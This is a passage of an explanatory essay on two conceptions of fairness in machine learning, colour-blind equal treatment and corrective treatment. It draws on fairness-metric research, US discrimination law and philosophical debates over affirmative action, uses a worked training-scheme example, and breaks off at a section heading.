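# Equal treatment and corrective treatment: two conceptions of fairness in machine learning

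## What the two conceptions say

Fairness in machine learning is a field of research on decisions about people that computer models make or help people make. Banks use models to estimate whether applicants will repay loans, employers use them to rank job candidates, and universities use them to sort applications. These models learn from records of earlier cases, which come from societies where race, sex and other group memberships have long affected who got what. The field grew quickly from about 2016, though psychometricians had argued since the 1960s over what makes an educational test fair to different groups.

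Under the equal-treatment conception, also called colour-blind, a decision is fair when group membership counts neither for nor against anyone. Under the corrective conception, fairness permits or requires deliberately treating groups differently to offset injustice. People on both sides condemn a lender who turns away black applicants out of contempt. They disagree over proposals to give a disadvantaged group better results than the ordinary rule would.

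### A definition and its source

Technical papers often repeat a definition found in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019), which defines fairness in decision-making as "the absence of any prejudice or favoritism" toward a person or group because of their "inherent or acquired characteristics". *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, November 2026) still gave it as the common definition in the technical literature.

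The survey gives the definition twice, once without a source and once with credit to *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018). Nripsuta Saxena is an author of both. But the 2018 paper defines fairness differently, as the absence of "any bias" based on characteristics "that are irrelevant in the particular context of decision-making". For this definition it cites *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of tools that predict reoffending. The preprint of that study contains no such definition, but Chouldechova writes there that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". This chain of citations therefore leads to no argument for the definition that so many papers repeat.

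Along the way, "bias" became "prejudice or favoritism", and the clause about relevance dropped out. The second change matters more, because without that clause the definition, taken literally, condemns nearly every selection. A repayment record, for example, is an acquired characteristic, but hardly anybody thinks a bank unfair for favouring applicants who repaid their last loan. With the clause, fairness depends on which characteristics are relevant, and the two camps disagree about that. A supporter of correction can say that race is relevant to a decision when exclusion by race shaped the applicants' records.

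The experiments in the 2018 paper are also hard to reconcile with a colour-blind reading. Saxena and colleagues asked 1,800 people in the United States to judge ways of dividing $50,000 between two loan applicants, one black and one white, with known repayment rates. Participants gave most support to dividing the money in proportion to those rates, whichever applicant had the higher rate. When the gap between the rates was wide, however, they rated giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate as fairer than an equal split only if that applicant was black. Saxena and colleagues saw some support for affirmative action in this, though it is rather indirect, since no option gave the larger share to the applicant with the lower rate.

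### Three ways to read it

In ordinary speech, "prejudice" means a state of mind, so the definition may forbid only hostile motives. That test is narrow, because prejudice is just one of six accounts of what makes discrimination wrong listed in *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. In the other five, the wrong is using an irrelevant trait, generalising too coarsely, demeaning people, holding against them something they cannot control, or compounding an earlier injustice. A motive test also fits models badly, because a model has no motives and the test can apply only to the people who build and use it. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide for practitioners, defines unfair behaviour by its harm to people rather than by motive, on the grounds that the causes are hard to tell apart.

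Or the definition may be about inputs: a decision is fair if group membership plays no part in it. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. The legal principle behind it is anti-classification, which holds that decision-makers should not sort people by characteristics such as race or sex, whatever their purpose. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, put it formally. Split what the model receives about a person, x, into the protected features and the rest, x_u, and write d(x) for the decision. Anti-classification then requires

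d(x) = d(x′) whenever x_u = x′_u.

Under equal treatment, two people who differ only in race or sex get the same decision. Laypeople often think of fairness this way. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 12 participants wrote 18 fairness criteria about procedure, 10 of which barred certain features from the model's training. One participant barred gender, foreign-worker status and the telephone field.

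A third reading is that results should not differ between groups without a good reason. *FairRF* (2026), a software-engineering paper, repeats the definition almost word for word and then turns to group measures such as statistical parity. Statistical parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, so men and women would have the same probability of admission to a university. Mehrabi and colleagues include both unawareness and statistical parity in their list of ten formal definitions, although a model can satisfy one and badly fail the other.

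An example in the same survey shows how much depends on what counts as "a good reason". In a widely used income dataset, men on average earn more than women and work more hours per week. Mehrabi and colleagues say that a rule which equalised average pay while ignoring hours would produce "reverse discrimination" against men. They treat hours as a justification and don't look further, whereas someone on the corrective side would want to know why the women work fewer paid hours.

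### Favouritism and remedy

A definition of fairness that bans only prejudice permits corrective treatment, since a college can reserve places for a group it used to exclude without thinking less of anybody. A definition that also bans favouritism seems to forbid this, because the college favours the group on the basis of an inherent characteristic. Taken at face value, then, the standard definition settles the dispute in favour of equal treatment by its wording alone.

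In *The AI Fairness Myth*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) quote this definition and object to it. They call a complete absence of prejudice and favouritism unrealistic, and argue that preferential treatment of historically marginalised groups is no "act of favoritism" but "a necessary corrective measure". Presumably they take favouritism to mean preference without a good reason, and think a remedy has one. This argument works if the remedy is owed, but that is what is in dispute. Their replacement definition asks that systems not "perpetuate, reinforce, or amplify existing societal biases". This is weaker than the position they want to defend, because a lottery among applicants might well meet it without preferring any group. Theirs is a position paper, and they present the idea as not yet validated.

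Other writers would rather give up the word "fairness". Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, argue that attempts at fair machine learning keep failing because they rest on an idealised picture of society. They propose "doing away with fairness" and sending resources to people whom institutions have systematically deprived. Davis and Williams repeat the criticism in the title of a later book, *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026). *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) uses a milder label, "affirmative" algorithms, and reports their proponents' main complaint that in an unjust society a merely fair algorithm obscures the background injustice. Whether correction is a kind of fairness or a rival to it makes little difference to what a model would do, so the name "corrective conception" can cover both views.

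The corrective conception requires more than preferring the worse-off group. Someone who holds it must identify an injustice, past or continuing, and show that it still affects the people the decision concerns. The different treatment must then aim to offset that effect, so a manager's preference for hiring cousins does not count as correction. The preference need not be permanent. Nepomuceno and Petrillo, for example, would favour certain groups only until everyone has equal chances. The weak version of the conception permits decision-makers to make such corrections, while the strong version requires them to.

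Supporters of the equal-treatment conception reject giving weight to a person's group when making a decision about them. They can still accept that some groups have had worse chances in life and that fair decisions may produce unequal results. They can also support heavy public spending on poor schools.

### From records to decisions

*Machine learning fairness notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists the usual inputs of a lending model, including credit history, income, employment, the amount requested, address and age. The model learns from past loans with known outcomes how combinations of these inputs relate to default, and then produces a score for each new applicant. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's notation, the true risk is r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that someone with features x has the outcome Y, and the score s(x) is the model's approximation of it. Somebody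 then chooses a cut-off t, and people with s(x) ≥ t get one decision while the rest get the other. A complaint about fairness may concern the score, which is a prediction, or the cut-off, which is a policy.

It may also concern what the model learned to predict. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a system for screening applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School, built from records of earlier manual screening. The system linked some birthplaces and addresses with a lower likelihood of acceptance. It had learned to predict whom the earlier screeners would have accepted rather than who would make a good doctor.

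A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law generally forbids discrimination. A proxy is an input that is not protected but carries information about a protected attribute. Mehrabi and colleagues give the example of residential zip code, which can correlate with race because neighborhoods differ in racial makeup. A group-aware model has the protected attribute as an input when it makes a decision. A group-blind model does not, but its inputs may still include many proxies.

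The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. Chouldechova worked with records from Broward County, Florida, on defendants whom courts had scored with COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Over two years the recorded base rate of reoffending was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. A score has calibration if people who receive it go on to have the outcome at the same rate in every group. For two groups A and B, and for every score s:

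P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B).

COMPAS's high-risk ratings were right about equally often for black and white defendants. But ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. Chouldechova proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates and a high-risk rating is right equally often in both, the groups cannot have both the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of missed cases.

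US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means an unjustified unequal effect of a rule that is neutral on its face. The leading case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). As Corbett-Davies and Goel recount it, the company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which drastically limited the eligibility of black employees. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive. The same disparity would have been lawful if the diploma had been necessary for the work. EU law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Grazioso and colleagues stress that under EU law a statistical gap between groups is not in itself discrimination, though it can require the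 decision-maker to prove that no discrimination occurred.

Disparate treatment corresponds to fairness judged by a decision's inputs, and disparate impact to fairness judged by its results. Correction by group membership explicitly treats people differently, so its legal defenders tend to appeal to another principle, anti-subordination. Under this principle, decisions should not maintain a group's low standing, even if avoiding this requires considering who belongs to the group.

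### Three uses of group membership

Someone who knows which applicants belong to which group can do quite different things with the knowledge.

In auditing use, the model decides and an auditor only measures how the results compare across groups. *Relative notions of fairness* recommends such comparisons to catch people who deliberately discriminate through proxies, such as by using first names to tell men from women. An audit can also take place before any harm has happened. Grazioso and colleagues point out that the EU definition of indirect discrimination covers a disadvantage that a practice would produce.

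Predictive use makes forecasts more accurate, whichever group benefits. Women are generally less likely than men with similar criminal records to act violently later, so a score that ignores sex can overstate a woman's risk and encourage needlessly harsh decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin and other jurisdictions adopted gender-specific tools for this reason. These tools benefit women, but men lose when a car insurer uses the same logic to charge them more.

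Corrective use gives a disadvantaged group better outcomes than the predictions alone would give, for example through reserved places. Predictive use can look corrective when it happens to raise the group's scores, but it is still predictive if the user would keep the attribute in the model even if it lowered those scores.

Accepting one use of protected attributes does not commit anyone to the others. A strict believer in equal treatment can accept their use in audits and reject the rest. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept predictive use. They would usually build the most accurate score available, including protected attributes where these help, and then apply one cut-off to everybody. They oppose rules that force error rates to match across groups, but they allow that separate lending standards for separate groups could, over time, lead to a better spread of wealth. *Algorithmic Reparation*,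 by Davis and colleagues, comes close to the reverse position. It supports correction, but it counts among the harms of algorithms a health-insurance pricing scheme that charges Black men more because of their rates of chronic illness. Those prices could be perfectly accurate. The objection is that they charge victims of oppression more for a difference that oppression created. Anyone asking whether a model should have access to an applicant's race therefore needs to specify the purpose.

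### A training scheme with 120 places

A hypothetical training scheme illustrates the disagreement. It has 120 places and 400 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. A model gives each applicant a high, medium or low score. In both groups, applicants with these scores have a 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 chance, respectively, of completing the training successfully, so the score is calibrated.

| | High (0.8) | Medium (0.5) | Low (0.2) | Applicants | Expected successes if all took part |
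|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 80 | 40 | 200 | 112 |
| Group B | 40 | 80 | 80 | 200 | 88 |

The base rates are 56% in group A and 44% in group B. Suppose the scheme sets a common cut-off and admits every high scorer. This fills the 120 places exactly, with 80 people from A and 40 from B, and yields 0.8 × 120 = 96 expected successes, the most possible for that number of places. The admission rate is 40% in A and 20% in B. The rates also differ among applicants who would succeed if admitted, at 64 out of 112 in A (57%) and 32 out of 88 in B (36%).

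Under the equal-treatment conception, this result is fair, judging by the table alone. Everyone with a 0.8 chance of success gets in and nobody with a 0.5 chance does, regardless of group. The gap in admission rates is not an objection by itself, because the chance of success seems to be a good reason for it. Fairness also depends on how the model produced the scores. If it used group membership as an input, a strict adherent would object, but someone who shares Corbett-Davies and Goel's outlook would not, as long as this improved the predictions.

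The table doesn't show why group B has half as many high scorers, which is the main fact for someone who holds the corrective conception. If B's schools were worse because officials underfunded them for decades, the common cut-off carries that wrong into the next stage of people's lives, and the scheme may, or must, do something about it. If the groups differ for a reason that involves no wrong, there is nothing to correct and the 80–40 split can stand. Someone who holds this conception therefore need not call the result unfair before knowing its cause. Demanding equal admission rates whatever the cause would be a different view.

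*Relative notions of fairness* distinguishes narrow, middle and broad ideas of equal opportunity, which help to classify these answers. The narrow idea is to treat people similarly if they are similar now, as the common cut-off does. The middle idea is to treat people who seem dissimilar as similar when the difference comes from something decision-makers ought to discount, such as past injustice. A medium scorer from group B might then have as good a claim as a high scorer from group A. The broad idea concerns how society as a whole lets people of similar ability and ambition reach similar results, so the failure may have occurred years before anyone applied to the scheme. But the scheme has only 120 places, and high scorers fill them all. Giving group B another place means taking it from someone in group A with a 0.8 chance of success and giving it to someone with a 0.5 chance.

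## The case for treating people alike whatever their group

A supporter of equal treatment would leave that place with the applicant from group A. The arguments for doing so come mostly from the American debate over race, and most concern how people, rather than models, allocate jobs, contracts and school places.

Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented when the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896). "Our constitution is color-blind," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Handout H*. Just before that line, he called the white race dominant in education, wealth and power, and predicted that it would stay so. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, includes a complaint that Chief Justice John Roberts quoted the famous line without those sentences. Teaching American History's *Can the Constitution Be Colorblind?*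 defends Harlan by arguing that he was separating a social fact from what the law may recognise. This defence explains his description of white dominance better than his prediction that it would last. Harlan evidently saw no conflict between equality before the law and lasting inequality of wealth and power. Critics of colour-blindness object to it because it allows the two to coexist.

Roberts gave the ideal its modern slogan in *Parents Involved* (2007), a case about two school districts that considered race when assigning pupils, to keep their schools integrated. He wrote that the way to end racial discrimination "is to stop discriminating on the basis of race" (quoted by What So Proudly We Hail). According to HuffPost, Justice John Paul Stevens's dissent compared this to Anatole France's joke about the majestic equality of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges.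 The slogan persuades only someone who already thinks that segregating children and integrating them are the same kind of act, and that claim needs an argument.

Coleman Hughes argues for colour-blindness in his book *The End of Race Politics* (2024). Hughes (2024), in *Coleman Hughes on the New Racism*, defines it as treating people "without regard to race" in public policy and private life, and says that this doesn't mean pretending not to notice race. Muñoz (2024), in *Review of Coleman Hughes, The End of Race Politics*, points out that Hughes nevertheless supports hiring black police officers for black neighbourhoods and paying reparations to living victims of particular government abuses. Only the hiring departs from his definition, since a victim's claim to reparations rests on what the government did to her and not on her race.

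### Desert and merit

William Bradford Reynolds, who ran the US Justice Department's civil rights division under President Reagan, argued in 1984 that inheriting membership in a group does not entitle anyone to preference over people outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Affirmative Action* quotes his conclusion that favouring black people at the expense of innocent white people is no better than the reverse.

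Reynolds's premise is hard to deny, but few policies conflict with it. Eidelson observes in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) that real affirmative-action programmes hardly ever treat race as a ground of desert. They use it as an imperfect proxy for something that does bear on desert, such as the likelihood of having suffered certain disadvantages, or they sort people by race to get the benefits of integration. Hughes objects to the first use on the grounds that if disadvantage is what matters, programmes should measure it directly. The second use isn't based on desert, so Reynolds's premise doesn't count against it.

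A more troubling objection is that the winner under a neutral rule may not deserve the place either. The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1978 that some white applicants have better qualifications only because they never faced the obstacles that their black competitors did. Thomas Nagel, in *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination* (1973), thought that justice doesn't require preferences but that they aren't seriously unjust, because the system they depart from is already unjust. The objection applies to a model as much as to an admissions committee. An applicant's 0.8 chance of completing the training scheme may owe much to a well-funded school, and the score forecasts whether she will finish without adjusting for how she gained her abilities.

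Alan Goldman's defence of selection by competence avoids most of this because it doesn't depend on desert. A patient, for example, wants the better surgeon regardless of how she became better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action*, Goldman asked what rule rational people would agree on for filling positions. They would choose competence, partly because everybody is better off when competent people do the work, and partly because people have a right to an equal opportunity to succeed through productive effort.

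But the second ground led Goldman to an exception. Where opportunities elsewhere in society are unequal, awarding jobs by competence may compound the injustice, so he allowed short-term departures from the rule if they would make it operate more fairly later. The most carefully built principle of merit in that debate therefore permits some correction. Carl Cohen, another critic of preferences, wanted to ban them however good their purpose, and Goldman's rule doesn't go that far.

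### Judging people as individuals

American judges have often said that the state must treat each citizen as an individual, not merely as a member of a race, religion or sex. Eidelson complains that the Supreme Court has hardly tried to explain what this means, and offers his own account. On this account, people are individuals in the morally important sense because they can shape their lives by their own choices. To respect this, a decision-maker must give reasonable weight to the available evidence of those choices. An employer who rejects a black applicant because of her race, without reading her record, treats her as if she had no part in making herself who she is.

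On this account, the employer is at fault for leaving out the applicant's record. Someone who considers both the record and the applicant's race has left nothing out, so Eidelson concludes that respect for individuality does not support a general ban on considering race. It may sometimes even require considering race. If teachers underrate black pupils, a lukewarm reference for a black pupil is weaker evidence of low ability than the same reference for a white pupil.

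Philosophers disagree about what it means to treat someone as an individual. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that we do so when we take into account all the relevant information reasonably available, statistical or not. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, repeat Eidelson's criticism that this definition reduces a particular wrong to general carelessness with evidence. They also argue, against Eidelson, that wrongly locking a person up disregards her autonomy but not necessarily her individuality. They propose that we attend to people as agents with their own beliefs, desires and intentions. None of the three accounts rules out using race as one input among many. On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, a group-aware model with forty relevant inputs does better at treating applicants as individuals than a group-blind model that uses only income and postcode.

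Defenders of colour-blindness reply that racial distinctions carry an insulting social meaning, whatever the intention behind them. Eidelson grants that this might justify limits on integration policies, though he thinks courts should then impose them "with regret rather than indignation". Defenders also appeal to individual rights. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the idea of a creditor or debtor race is alien to the Constitution's focus on the individual, which suggests that nobody should lose a place for the sake of a balance between groups. Eidelson answers that this argument assumes a right not to lose out because of race without explaining where that right comes from.

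His argument about individuality seems the stronger one. However, his example of the biased reference is about reading the evidence accurately, which is predictive use. He has removed one objection to preferences that go beyond the evidence, but he has not given a reason for them.

### Who gains and who pays

Judith Jarvis Thomson defended job preferences for women and black Americans in 1973 as redress for their past exclusion. Robert Simon, George Sher and Goldman replied that, as redress, preferences go to the wrong people. The beneficiaries have good educational credentials, so they are the members of their group least likely to have been harmed by past wrongs. The people who lose out are young white men looking for their first jobs, who are the least likely to have committed those wrongs.

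The same thing can happen with a score and a cut-off. Suppose the training scheme adds a bonus of 0.3 to the score of everyone in group B. The 80 medium scorers in group B now tie with the 80 high scorers in group A. B's 40 high scorers gain nothing, because they would have got in anyway. B's 80 low scorers rise to 0.5 and still miss out, but if bad schools caused the gap, these are probably the people those schools harmed most. With a finer score, the people in group A who lost their places would be those just above the old cut-off, who are unlikely to be the most privileged in the group.

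Some evidence of this pattern comes from Harvard. In *Clinging to Racial Preferences*, published in The Liberal Patriot, Richard Kahlenberg reports that 71% of Harvard's black, Hispanic and Native American students came from the top socioeconomic fifth of those groups nationally. This suggests that the preference reached few of the worst off, though it doesn't show that these students were richer than their white classmates, because the figure compares them only with their own groups.

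Mary Anne Warren replied in 1977 with a defense of preferences for women. She argued that a man set back by a preference has very likely gained from sexism elsewhere in his life, or will, and that a woman helped by one has very likely lost from it. Rachels was less sure that the gains and losses would match. He conceded that preferences might wrong some white applicants, but thought that refusing to use preferences would wrong black applicants who had started with fewer advantages. Sher responded that if the point is to cancel unfair advantages, the preference has to vary with each applicant's background, which a flat bonus for a whole race or sex can't do.

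Someone who favours preferences can avoid this objection by no longer claiming that their purpose is redress. In the 1970s American courts made employers such as AT&T and the Alabama Highway Patrol meet numerical hiring targets for a time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry explains that the aim was to stop continuing discrimination, not to compensate anyone. If the aim is to change an institution, it matters less whether the particular recruits have suffered. The rejected applicants are still innocent, though, and the whole burden falls on a few people near the cut-off. Societies often burden innocent people, as when today's taxpayers service an old public debt, but a tax spreads the burden across many people.

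### Entrenchment and stigma

Some critics in the 1970s called preferences incoherent. Lisa Newton wrote that they violate the equality that defines citizenship, just as the old segregation laws did. William Bennett and Terry Eastland said that counting by race denies the goal of a society in which race doesn't matter. This argument is logically weak, because people can use something temporarily in order to stop needing it. Justice Harry Blackmun defended racial preferences on those terms in 1978. The charge that preferences entrench the importance of race therefore has to be a prediction about their effects.

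One way they could entrench race is by making it statistically informative. Muñoz cites a figure from Hughes's book: Asian applicants to Harvard scored 450 points higher on the SAT, the main US admissions test, than black applicants with the same chance of admission. When a college has different standards for different groups, he argues, classmates can infer something about a student's scores from her race that they otherwise couldn't. In the training scheme with a common cut-off, every trainee has a 0.8 chance of success, so trainers can't infer anything about a trainee's chance from her group. If the scheme added the bonus of 0.3 and drew lots among the people who tied, on average 40 of the 80 trainees from group B would have only a 0.5 chance. A trainer who didn't know the individual scores would then have some reason to expect less of anyone from B, including the 40 who didn't need the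 bonus.

Hughes also worries that exaggerating racism discourages black people from trying. His grandfather, an engineer at General Electric, took a white colleague's advice that white specialists would never work for a black manager. About ten years later he asked for a management post, got it at once and had no trouble with his staff. But in the same years the company had put less skilled white managers over him, so the story supports both sides.

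The survey evidence is no more decisive. Gallup found that the share of black Americans who called relations between black and white people good fell from 70% in 2001 to 33% in 2021, and the share of white Americans from 62% to 43%. Hughes blames a race-conscious ideology that spread with smartphones and social media from about 2013. But American colleges had been giving racial preferences for about thirty years by 2001, when most people in both groups still thought relations were good. The polls are therefore not good evidence that preferences caused the later decline.

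Colour-blindness may stigmatise people too. *The Indignities of Color Blindness*, a law-review essay, argues that an institution that considers every part of an applicant's background except race treats racial identity as inferior to other kinds. Muñoz adds that Americans often say "race" when they mean an ethnic group with its own history and culture, which people may reasonably want to keep. A defender can reply that a public office can ignore religion when hiring and not insult anyone's faith. That seems right for a job application, but Hughes's principle also covers private life, where it is harder to see why someone shouldn't prefer a black church or college.

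### Who chooses the groups

Even someone who thinks a preference could be fair in principle may doubt that anybody can be trusted to design one. Designers have to decide which groups qualify, who belongs to them and how much help they get. La Noue (2025), in *The Widening Effect of Students for Fair Admissions*, quotes what the justices said about the usual racial categories when the Supreme Court rejected racial preferences in college admissions in 2023. Roberts called them "imprecise", "overbroad" and "arbitrary". Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that bureaucrats had drawn them up without help from anthropologists or other experts, and that federal regulators had warned against using them to decide eligibility for programmes. The districts in *Parents Involved* used cruder categories. Seattle classed children as white or nonwhite, which put a child of Korean immigrants and a descendant of slaves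 in the same group.

Critics also distrust what officials say about the policies. The Heritage Foundation's *Reforming Affirmative Action in Employment* accused the Clinton administration of disowning quotas while encouraging "numerical goals and timetables". Muñoz cites two polls from February 2019, in which 73% of Americans told Pew that race should not be a factor in college admissions and 61% told Gallup that they supported affirmative action for racial minorities. He takes this as a sign that the name "affirmative action" hides a policy people reject, though some of the supporters in Gallup's poll may have had outreach or extra teaching in mind.

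Distrust of decision-makers can count against neutral rules too, since someone has to choose them. The company in *Griggs* chose a diploma requirement that had little to do with the work, and courts in the 1970s ordered certain employers to meet numerical hiring targets because they didn't trust them to stop excluding people. The best reply is that an outsider can test whether a neutral criterion predicts job performance, while no similar test shows how large a preference should be. This advantage only helps where somebody carries out the test.

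### A preference written in code

Automation makes several of these complaints more exact. A human reader can give race more weight in one file than in another, and need never say how much. A programmer has to write something like this:

admit if s(x) + b·1[g = B] ≥ t

The score s(x) and the cut-off t are as before, g is the applicant's recorded group, and the bracketed term is 1 for people in group B and 0 for everyone else. Within group B, a surgeon's daughter gets the same bonus b as a boy whose parents never finished school. Every applicant must also have a value for g, including those with one parent from each group.

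In *Parents Involved*, Justice Anthony Kennedy objected to "a systematic, individual typing by race". He meant a box that parents ticked when registering a child for school, but the phrase describes a database column that records race at least as well. Eidelson finds it unclear why such a label should be disrespectful in itself, particularly if people can choose their own or leave the field blank.

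A small change in b can change who gets a place. In the training scheme, a bonus of 0.29 has no effect, but 0.31 puts all of B's medium scorers ahead of everybody in group A, and B takes all 120 places. A score with more than three levels would make the jumps smaller, but the administrators would still have to pick a number and defend it to the people it shuts out. A colour-blind rule is easier to state and to check. An auditor can change the protected attribute in each applicant's file, rerun the model and see whether the decision changes.

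A supporter of correction might welcome all this. People can challenge a published bonus, and its designers can cap it or give it an end date, which answers much of the complaint about secrecy. The auditor's test also doesn't check for proxies, so a model can pass it and still sort people largely by race. Muñoz doubts that Americans would tolerate open, widespread and permanent preferences. If they wouldn't, publishing b might end the policy. That is mainly a point about politics, but it becomes one about fairness if officials owe the public an honest account of how they choose.

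The designers could also let b vary with each applicant's circumstances. The more they do so, the less they need the racial label.

### Help by disadvantage

Hughes would drop the race label altogether. In an interview with PBS (2024), he said that if the state wants to help disadvantaged people, it should do so by class, not race. A training scheme might then give extra points to applicants from poor families or bad schools. This would meet Sher's demand that help fit the person's background, and it would need no official list of races. Kahlenberg traces the idea to Martin Luther King's proposal for a "Bill of Rights for the Disadvantaged", which would cover all races. But Muñoz notes that in early 1964 King called for a programme of special treatment for black Americans.

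Kahlenberg cites a simulation with actual Harvard applicants in which economic preferences produced almost as much racial diversity as racial preferences, with an average SAT score at the 98th percentile. He also cites a College Board analysis of 60 selective colleges, where the black share of enrolment fell only from 7.5% in 2023 to 7.4% in 2024, after the Supreme Court's decision. The black share held steady at Yale and rose slightly at Duke, but fell sharply at MIT, Amherst and Brown.

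Kahlenberg has campaigned for class-based admissions for years, so his selection of evidence needs to be read with some care. Black enrolment mostly held up, but the figures don't show that class preferences were the reason. Colleges also changed their recruitment and financial aid, and La Noue thinks it will be hard to find out what admissions offices are really doing. Even if the number of black students is similar, they may not be the same people, since help by class would presumably favour poorer applicants over many of the better-off ones whom Harvard used to admit. Hughes considers that change an improvement.

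Income is also a poor measure of the disadvantage people have faced because of their race. The sociologist John Logan found that the average black or Hispanic household earning more than $75,000 lived in a less affluent neighbourhood than the average white household earning under $40,000. A selector can respond by adding neighbourhood and family wealth to the formula, and Yale now uses data on economic mobility in an applicant's census tract. But if the selector keeps adding measures until the old racial mix returns, race has guided every choice of measure even though the rule never mentions it. Kahlenberg openly wants racial diversity as well as economic diversity, while Hughes's argument would hold even if class-based help did not increase racial diversity.

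### The charge of protecting the status quo

The sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva thinks colour-blindness mostly serves to excuse inequality. He describes white Americans who favour equality in the abstract but oppose concrete measures to achieve it. They explain segregated neighbourhoods as the natural result of people's choices, attribute racial gaps to culture and play down discrimination. In his view, this lets them keep their advantages without guilt. An experiment by Evan Apfelbaum and colleagues (2010) gives his view some support. Primary-school pupils who had heard a colour-blind message were less likely to notice or report open racial discrimination.

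A principle can be true even if people use it as an excuse, and Hughes doesn't defend the status quo, since he wants laws against discrimination and aid for the poor. But he divides racial gaps into those that come from an unfair process and those that "arise naturally because of cultural and demographic differences", and the second kind sounds much like the explanations that Bonilla-Silva distrusts. Telling the two kinds apart in a lender's decisions requires comparing how applicants of different races fared, which takes records of race. A colour-blind lender therefore has good reason to accept the use of race records for auditing.

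Auditing won't close a gap that began before anybody applied. Hughes accepts that colour-blind policies tend to produce unequal results when groups start from unequal positions, and he relies on class-based aid to deal with the worst of those results. Someone who adopts his rule without the aid has little reply to Bonilla-Silva.

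## The case for treating groups differently to correct injustice

Defenders of correction have at least five arguments, which support different policies. If officials owe the members of group B compensation for bad schools, they could pay it in cash and leave the training scheme's cut-off alone. If the aim is to get people from B into a trade that hardly any of them practise, cash won't achieve that. The arguments also differ on who has a claim, who must meet it and when it ends.

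### Compensation for past wrongs

The popular statement of this argument comes from President Lyndon Johnson's *Commencement Address at Howard University* (1965). Johnson told the graduates of this historically black university that it was not completely fair to take a person "hobbled by chains" for years, bring him to the starting line of a race and tell him he was free to compete. The image suggests that the runner is owed something for past wrongs, but much of the speech was about present disadvantages. Johnson said that black and white unemployment rates had been about the same 35 years earlier, but that the black rate was now twice as high. He wanted to remove such disadvantages through jobs, decent housing, schooling, welfare and medical care, and did not ask employers or colleges to prefer black applicants.

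Thomson defended preferences in hiring as amends that justice, or at least common decency, requires. She confined her defence to cases where the candidates are equally qualified, though she suggested that it could go further. Bernard Boxill, another philosopher writing on the subject in the 1970s, answered the complaint that preferences help the least harmed by arguing that a person who has suffered less than others may still have been wronged. He also distinguished compensation, which makes up for a disadvantage whoever caused it, from reparation, which includes an admission by the wrongdoer. An unannounced bonus in a model's code couldn't be reparation in this sense, because nobody would be admitting a wrong.

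On this argument, people have a claim against the officials or employers who harmed them, or against the institutions that succeeded them, and the claim ends when those responsible have made up for the harm. A decision rule would therefore need evidence of harm, such as a record that an applicant attended one of the underfunded schools. Group membership is at best a substitute for missing records. Thomson restricts the preference to equal candidates, so group membership would only break ties. In the training scheme, this would make no difference with 120 places, because every high scorer gets in. With 110 places, all 40 high scorers from group B would get in, along with 70 of the 80 from group A. But a model that scores people to several decimal places produces few exact ties, so its designers would have to decide how close two scores must be to count as equal.

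### Group hierarchy

In 1976 the legal scholar Owen Fiss proposed a different reading of the US Constitution's promise of equal protection of the laws. Courts had mostly treated it as a limit on unfair classification. Fiss wanted them to read it as a ban on laws that harm the status of disadvantaged groups, as the law-review article *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction* explains. He was thinking above all of black Americans, who had been at the bottom of society for generations and had little political power to change this. His proposal became the classic statement of anti-subordination.

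History matters less on this view, because the wrong is the group's low position and whatever keeps it there, so nobody has to trace a present disadvantage to a particular culprit. A rule can be wrong even if it never mentions race, and sorting people by race can be right if it helps to end the hierarchy. As long as the hierarchy lasts, members of the group have a claim against any institution with enough power to affect their standing. Only the lower-ranked group has this claim, so a firm run by men could prefer women on these grounds but could not prefer men.

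Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel (2003) doubted that anti-classification is as separate from the concern with group subordination as it looks. They argued that a ban on classifying by race doesn't define what counts as classifying, and that American judges have decided this partly by considering, often tacitly, whether a practice harms a group's standing. For example, police use race when they look for a suspect whom a witness described as white, but few people call that discrimination.

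A lender's score could be calibrated and developed without malice and still fail this test by keeping a group out of home ownership. But databases don't record a group's standing, so the designers would have to choose something to measure, such as the group's share of home loans, and decide which groups count. Justice Lewis Powell, whose opinion decided the *Bakke* case of 1978, thought that judges had no principled way to pick the groups that deserve special protection and would end up making political decisions. That is a good reason not to leave the choice to a court or a bank's engineers, but a weaker reason not to leave it to a legislature.

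### Opportunity

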